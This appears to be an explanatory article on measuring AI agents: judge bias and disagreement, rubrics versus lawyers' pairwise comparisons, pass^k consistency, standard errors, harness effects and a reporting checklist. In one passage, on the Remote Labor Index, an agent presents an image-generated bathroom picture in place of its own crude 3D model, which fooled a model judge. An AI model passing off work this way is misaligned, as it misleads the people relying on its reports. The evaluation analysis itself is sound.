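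Using judges from different companies is meant to limit bias, which is the reason Grupen and colleagues give for Harvey's averaging across model families. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, found some evidence of this bias when it had three models grade the same benchmark. Claude Opus scored itself 4.6 points higher than the other two judges scored it. Favoritism does not explain why Gemini topped Vals AI's ranking, since neither judge was from the Gemini family. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 5.0%, and GPT-6 Astra 7.1%.

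### Why judges disagree in clusters

Small differences between judges can produce large differences in all-pass scores. If two judges disagreed about 5% of criteria, and each disagreement were independent of the others, they would agree on all 60 criteria for only about 5% of reports (0.95⁶⁰).

Real disagreements are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The judges will disagree on many reports about a vague criterion, such as one that requires a report to explain a risk "clearly", but rarely about one that requires a particular dollar amount. An ambiguous report can also make them disagree about several related criteria at once, for example if it mentions the Pinnacle license only in a footnote. At the same 5% rate, an average of three disagreements per report, the judges could agree completely on half the reports and disagree about six criteria in each of the others.

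Judges also differ in strictness. In Tessl's test, Sonnet was the most generous judge and GPT-5.5 the strictest, and their scores differed by 6.9 points on average. One model's score on a single group of tasks varied by 47 points, and only the top model kept the same rank under all three judges. Tessl's test did not cover legal work, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 come from the same model families as the two judges that grade Harvey's benchmark.

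A small difference in strictness between judges can greatly change an all-pass score, which counts a report only if it meets every criterion. For example, if one judge accepts 98% of the criteria in a set of reports and another accepts 96%, and the rejections are independent, the first will pass 30% of the reports and the second 9%. The average of about 19% doesn't reflect either judge's standard.

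Two judges can also reach the same verdict on a report while disagreeing about individual criteria. For example, one may fail it for omitting a deadline and the other for miscalculating the total exposure. Agreement on verdicts can therefore look high simply because most reports fail. A useful evaluation of the judges would give their agreement on criteria, their agreement on whole reports, and the share of reports that only one judge passed.

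### Faulty criteria and missing evidence

Two judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong if the criterion is faulty. Harvey removed the 17 impossible criteria from its private tasks and replaced a source document that did not match its task. The 17 criteria were only about 0.2% of the total, but under all-pass grading each could make an agent fail a whole task. If each was in a different task, a perfect agent could have scored no more than 86%.

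A designer can look for such criteria by listing the ones that every model fails. Some of these will just be difficult. A lawyer can tell which by trying to meet each one using only the agent's instruction and files. This is the legal equivalent of testing a reference solution, and it also shows whether a criterion depends on a fact missing from the files.

An agent can also do the work correctly and fail because the judge doesn't receive all of its output. The harness originally lost Word's tracked changes, which show what a lawyer added and removed, and Vals AI contributed a fix to Harvey's public code. Later changes let judges read Word comments and receive reports saved through certain folder shortcuts.

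### What lawyers prefer when they read the whole document

Even a fair judge with a sound rubric may miss what lawyers value in a document. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with a simpler method in which a lawyer reads two documents and picks the better one. Its 30 tasks came from an older Harvey benchmark and included drafting a client email and preparing questions for jurors. Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI supported the study.

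The researchers built differences in quality into the documents so that neither method would be used to define quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions, and varied its instructions on six traits, such as analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, evaluated the documents. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

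| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better version won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the method recovered the intended order exactly, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the intended one. A single comparison by a lawyer was wrong about a third of the time, but the lawyers' correlation was still close to 1 because the researchers pooled the comparisons for each task, with about 17 for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison were independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time.

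Rubrics did badly partly because any two versions received the same score on a single criterion about three quarters of the time. Those ties may be appropriate, since all three versions came from the same model with the same source passages and may often have contained the same legal points. A rubric that checks whether a report identifies a risk should give equal credit to two reports that both identify it, even if one explains it better.

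Length may also explain part of the lawyers' success, because the better versions were usually longer and lawyers may favor longer documents regardless of quality. The researchers repeated 300 comparisons after rewriting the weaker version to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that share would lower the success rate for comparisons from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. This correction may be too large, because a legal analysis that considers more exceptions will naturally be longer. The rubrics may also have benefited from length.

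All eight models tested as judges also picked the better version more often when comparing documents than when using rubrics. But their preferences did not always match the lawyers'. For comparisons, the rank correlation with the lawyers' order was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better substitute for a lawyer.

### Whether legal quality has a right answer

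The lawyers in JudgmentBench often disagreed. A lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task in 66.2% of cases. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because lawyers generally saw different examples of each quality level, and some probably reflects differences in what lawyers want.

In *LegalBench2*, Guha argues that tests such as LegalBench and Harvey's benchmark treat legal work as right or wrong and assume that experts agree on which it is. Much legal work, Guha says, is instead better or worse, and experts can reasonably disagree about which of two documents is better. LegalBench2 therefore ranks responses by the preferences of several lawyers, on tasks that include transactions, litigation and legal aid. Guha also proposes ranking models separately for each lawyer, so that a partner who likes short, decisive advice could choose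 a different model from a colleague who wants every exception explained.

Preferences can show that one Crestview report is better than another, but both may omit the Pinnacle license. A firm deciding whether to send a report to a client needs to know whether it is good enough, which requires a fixed standard. The firm could use a report it already considers acceptable as that standard, but the lawyer comparing a new report with it would still have to notice that the license was missing.

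Comparisons can also stop saving time as the number of models grows. Three documents make three pairs, so lawyers in JudgmentBench did the same number of evaluations with either method. Comparing all 44 models in Vals AI's table would take 946 pairs per task, or about 30 hours at 1.9 minutes each, while scoring all 44 reports with a rubric would take about three and a half hours. Comparing only a sample of the pairs would avoid much of this work but make the results somewhat less precise.

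Defenders of rubrics say that a rubric can explain a low score. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice with 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items, gives the example of a couple who divorced on paper but continued to live together, then disputed how to divide lottery winnings and other property. A judge without a rubric gave one model's answer 76.5 points out of 80. With a rubric, the same answer received 49. The answer earned full marks for its conclusion but left out why the couple had divorced, missed a possible argument about the validity of a receipt, and did not cite a relevant article of the Civil Code.

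This is one chosen example, and the rubric's author might have been too strict about the missing article. But another lawyer can examine that decision in the list of deductions and dispute it, while a preference for one document over another offers no comparable detail to examine. Yang and colleagues defend rubrics on similar grounds, and suggest using them to guide lawyers' comparisons instead of adding up points.

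The choice between criteria and comparisons depends on what the designer needs to know. If missing a contract would harm the client, a criterion should require the report to cover it. If the remaining differences concern tone, emphasis or strategy, comparisons by several lawyers are likely to be more informative than further criteria. JudgmentBench does not show whether comparisons would work better than Harvey's newer rubrics, which test for planted issues and use all-pass grading instead of points.

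### Software tests and legal rubrics compared

| | Software test | Legal rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same code gets the same result unless the test is flaky | The result can change with the judge, and a vague criterion can divide even experienced lawyers |
| Cost of building it | Often little, because the project already has tests | High, because lawyers write the criteria for each task, about 60 on average in Harvey's benchmark |
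| Cost of using it | Usually milliseconds to minutes of computer time | Model fees for each report, or several minutes of a lawyer's time |
| Who wrote it and when | Usually the project's programmers, while making the original change | Lawyers working for the benchmark, before any agent attempts the task |
| What it leaves out | Inputs nobody tried, and whether the code is readable and well designed | Sound points that no criterion covers, false statements unless there is a separate check, and much of what makes advice persuasive or wise |

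## Reporting how reliable a restricted agent is

Designers usually run a restricted agent once on each task and report the share it passes. That success rate doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same tasks if it ran them again. Suppose a shop's agent handles 80% of refund requests correctly. If it always fails the same kind of request, staff can take over that kind, but if it has a one in five chance of failing on any request, they have to check all of them.

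### Two agents with the same success rate

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark that supplied the retail test of missing tools. Besides leaving the database in the right state, the agent has to give the customer the required information. The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so the same task can go well once and badly the next time. Two measures summarize repeated runs:

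- pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds.
- pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed.

If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and its pass^k is *p*ᵏ. The benchmark's figure for each metric is the average over all tasks. The table compares an erratic agent, which has an 80% chance of passing every task, with a steady agent, which always passes the same 80% of tasks and never passes the rest.

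| Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The erratic agent is better if a reliable verifier can pick out a successful attempt. For example, a programmer with good tests can run it four times and keep a patch that passes. If every run reaches a customer, the steady agent is better because staff can learn which requests not to give it.

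Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from *n* runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded, as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the fraction of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The designer has to calculate the estimate for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* instead would give both agents in the table 41%.

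OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if it had a 61% chance of passing each task, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks. So it solved some tasks reliably and others only on some runs. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from accuracy by dividing pass^k by the success rate. At *k* = 4, this gives 0.51 for the erratic agent and 1 for the steady one. An agent that always solves the same 10% of tasks also gets 1, so the ratio is useful only when reported with the success rate.

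### Whether consistency has risen with accuracy

Models newer than GPT-4o pass many more tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether newer models had also become more dependable. They ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each of tau-bench's airline tasks and GAIA's 165 questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.

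Their measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that passed. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. The erratic agent would score about 0.36 over many runs, and the steady agent would score 1.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency remained low for every model. The researchers' overall reliability score, which also covers changes in wording, technical faults and the agent's confidence, rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Low accuracy can also raise a small model's consistency score, since failing every time counts as perfectly consistent.

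The researchers switched off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it, but the agents' results still varied between runs, for reasons such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Tau-bench is a closed environment with a fixed set of tools, while agents in GAIA use the open web. Most leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench when the instructions were reworded, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. An agent that slightly misreads an instruction may still choose the right action if it has few to choose from, whereas on the web it may start a different search and move further from the task. These results are consistent with restriction making agents more reliable, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. Running the same tasks with and without the restrictions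 would be a better test.

An agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide to which cases a person should review to catch the remaining failures. On tau-bench, nearly all the models were badly overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could tell their successes from their failures even modestly well.

An average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. The most common violation of the airline's rules was a wrong charge or refund, which does more harm than an unanswered question. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs could still have an excellent average. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

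### How much a score could change by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks an agent might face. If the agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how much the score would typically change with a new sample of similar tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 27% on Harvey's 120 private legal tasks, so the standard error is about 4 points and the 95% range is about 19% to 35%.

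Such a table therefore doesn't reliably rank models with close scores. Grok 4.7 scored 18.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 17.5%, a difference of one task. Even Argon's lead of almost nine points over Grok is uncertain. If the two scores were independent, equally good models would differ by that much about one time in ten.

The models attempted the same tasks, however, so comparing them task by task can be more precise. Argon's lead is about 11 tasks. It might have completed 16 tasks that Grok failed, while Grok completed 5 that Argon failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A split of 26 to 15 would give Argon the same lead, but one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Readers can tell which split occurred only if the tester publishes each model's result on every task.

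Running each task several times may not make a score more precise. With one run on each of 120 tasks, the erratic and steady agents both have a standard error of 3.7 points. With four runs per task, the erratic agent's standard error falls to 1.8 points, but the steady agent's stays at 3.7 because rerunning a task that it always passes adds no information. A tester who treats 480 runs as 480 separate tasks can make a score look much more precise than it is.

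Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* page prints a margin beside most of the model's scores, such as 54.61% ± 4.81. It also gives a score of 100% a margin of ±0.00, which can't describe how the model would do on new tasks. The standard error formula likewise gives zero whenever an agent passes every task. Vercel's agent answered five out of five queries after the company cut its tools, but an agent with a true success rate of 55% would do that one time in twenty.

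### What the score belongs to

Testing on more tasks would narrow these ranges, but even a precise score describes the model only in one harness with one tool set. The retail agent, for example, did much worse without one required lookup tool, although the model was the same.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the harness more widely. It covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On two of the benchmarks, it compared a specialized harness, built for that kind of task, with a general-purpose one. The specialized harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on repairing software. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

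The best harness also depended on the model. On a set of web tasks, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Testing with only one of these harnesses would have favored one company's models. Costs varied more than scores. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, though their scores were two percentage points apart.

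Some failures came from the setup. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Setup faults can also raise scores. One harness for tau-bench included examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only when they had a model search the run logs, and they discarded those results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects may have changed.

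Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used these results, along with later additions and a second collection, to estimate how well a ranking would hold up if the tasks or harnesses changed. For a ranking of models, their measure can be written as

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*nh*))

*M* is the variation from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variation that arises because some models suit particular tasks, *H* is the variation that arises because some models suit particular harnesses, and *E* is the remaining variation. The tester uses *n* tasks and *h* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*n* and *E*/(*nh*) but doesn't change *H*/*h*. If *M* and *H* are equal, the reliability coefficient can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the tester uses. Four harnesses raise that limit to 0.8.

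On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more than adding tasks, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

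A company choosing an agent to deploy can therefore put much more trust in a test of the exact combination it will use than in a ranking of models. It should still be cautious about the test's score, since Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable than rankings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the mix of easy and hard tasks and the choice of judge can change a ranking.

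### From narrow scores to whole projects

A fixed combination can also do well on narrow tasks and badly on the larger job they belong to. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures performance on larger jobs, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

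The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators' overall judgements agreed more than 94% of the time, though agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails, and the best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

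In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On 240 projects, that is about 99 successes, up from 6, a far larger increase than sampling error could explain. It supports the conclusion that agents can now complete many whole freelance projects that they couldn't a year earlier.

The setup also changed, so it is less clear how much of the rise came from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Its agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours and $150 per project, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. The researchers found that the critic improved results.

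An agent's score also depends on how its work is graded. When the Center for AI Safety tried using a model as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was crude. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file. Anthropic's product page lists a score of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 but does not name the graders, harness or budget beside it, and refers readers to a separate document for the evaluation method. The score is close to the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5, which is weak evidence that the grading was about as strict.

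The same table shows how poorly narrow scores predict broad ones. OSWorld 2.1 tests whether an agent can use a computer's screen and programs, and FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a maintainer would accept its patch.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 42.8% | 20.8% |
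| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 32.4% | 17.9% |

Three of these models score around 80% or more on computer use but complete only about a fifth of the projects. Opus 5.5 is within four points of Fable 5.2 on both narrow tests but 20 points behind it on projects. The models rank in roughly the same order on the narrow tests and the projects, but the gaps between them differ in size. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer, so METR's time horizons can't be applied to this kind of work.

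Even the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, and it leaves out projects that require talking to a client, waiting for results or writing back-end software. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do 41.3% of remote work. It also doesn't show that the agent could do the same project well every time.

### A reporting checklist

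A report on a restricted agent should let readers work out what the score covers and how much a usable result costs. A usable result costs more than a single run because the total includes failed runs and reviews. Suppose a run costs $1.50 and 80% of runs pass the tests. A programmer spends $20 worth of time reviewing each passing patch and accepts 94% of them. With review, the average run costs $17.50 and produces 0.75 accepted patches, so each accepted patch costs about $23. Halving the model's price would save only about a dollar per accepted patch.

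The example column describes an invented agent that repairs faults in the calendar app.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task boundary | What the agent receives, what it must deliver and what it may change | Receives a bug report and the code; delivers a patch to one function |
| Excluded cases | How many cases the designer dropped, and why | 40 of 240 reports, because nobody could reproduce the fault |
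| Tools | The model and harness versions, every visible tool and what each permits | Named versions; a file editor, and a shell that can write only to the project folder |
| Network access | What the agent could reach, including old versions of the code | No network and no project history |
| Budget | Limits on steps, time and money, and how often runs reached them | 60 steps or $5; 3% of runs reached a limit |
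| Number of runs | Tasks, runs per task, success rate, pass^k and standard error | 200 tasks, four runs each; 80% success, pass^4 of 62%, standard error of at most 2.8 points |
| Verifier and its error rates | Who or what judged the work, and how often a review of passes and failures found mistakes | Hidden tests; 6 of 100 passing patches were wrong and 3 of 100 failing patches were right |
| Human help | What people did before, during and after the runs | People clarified 25 reports beforehand and did not intervene during runs |
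| Cost per accepted result | All runs and reviews, divided by the results that people accepted | $23 per patch |
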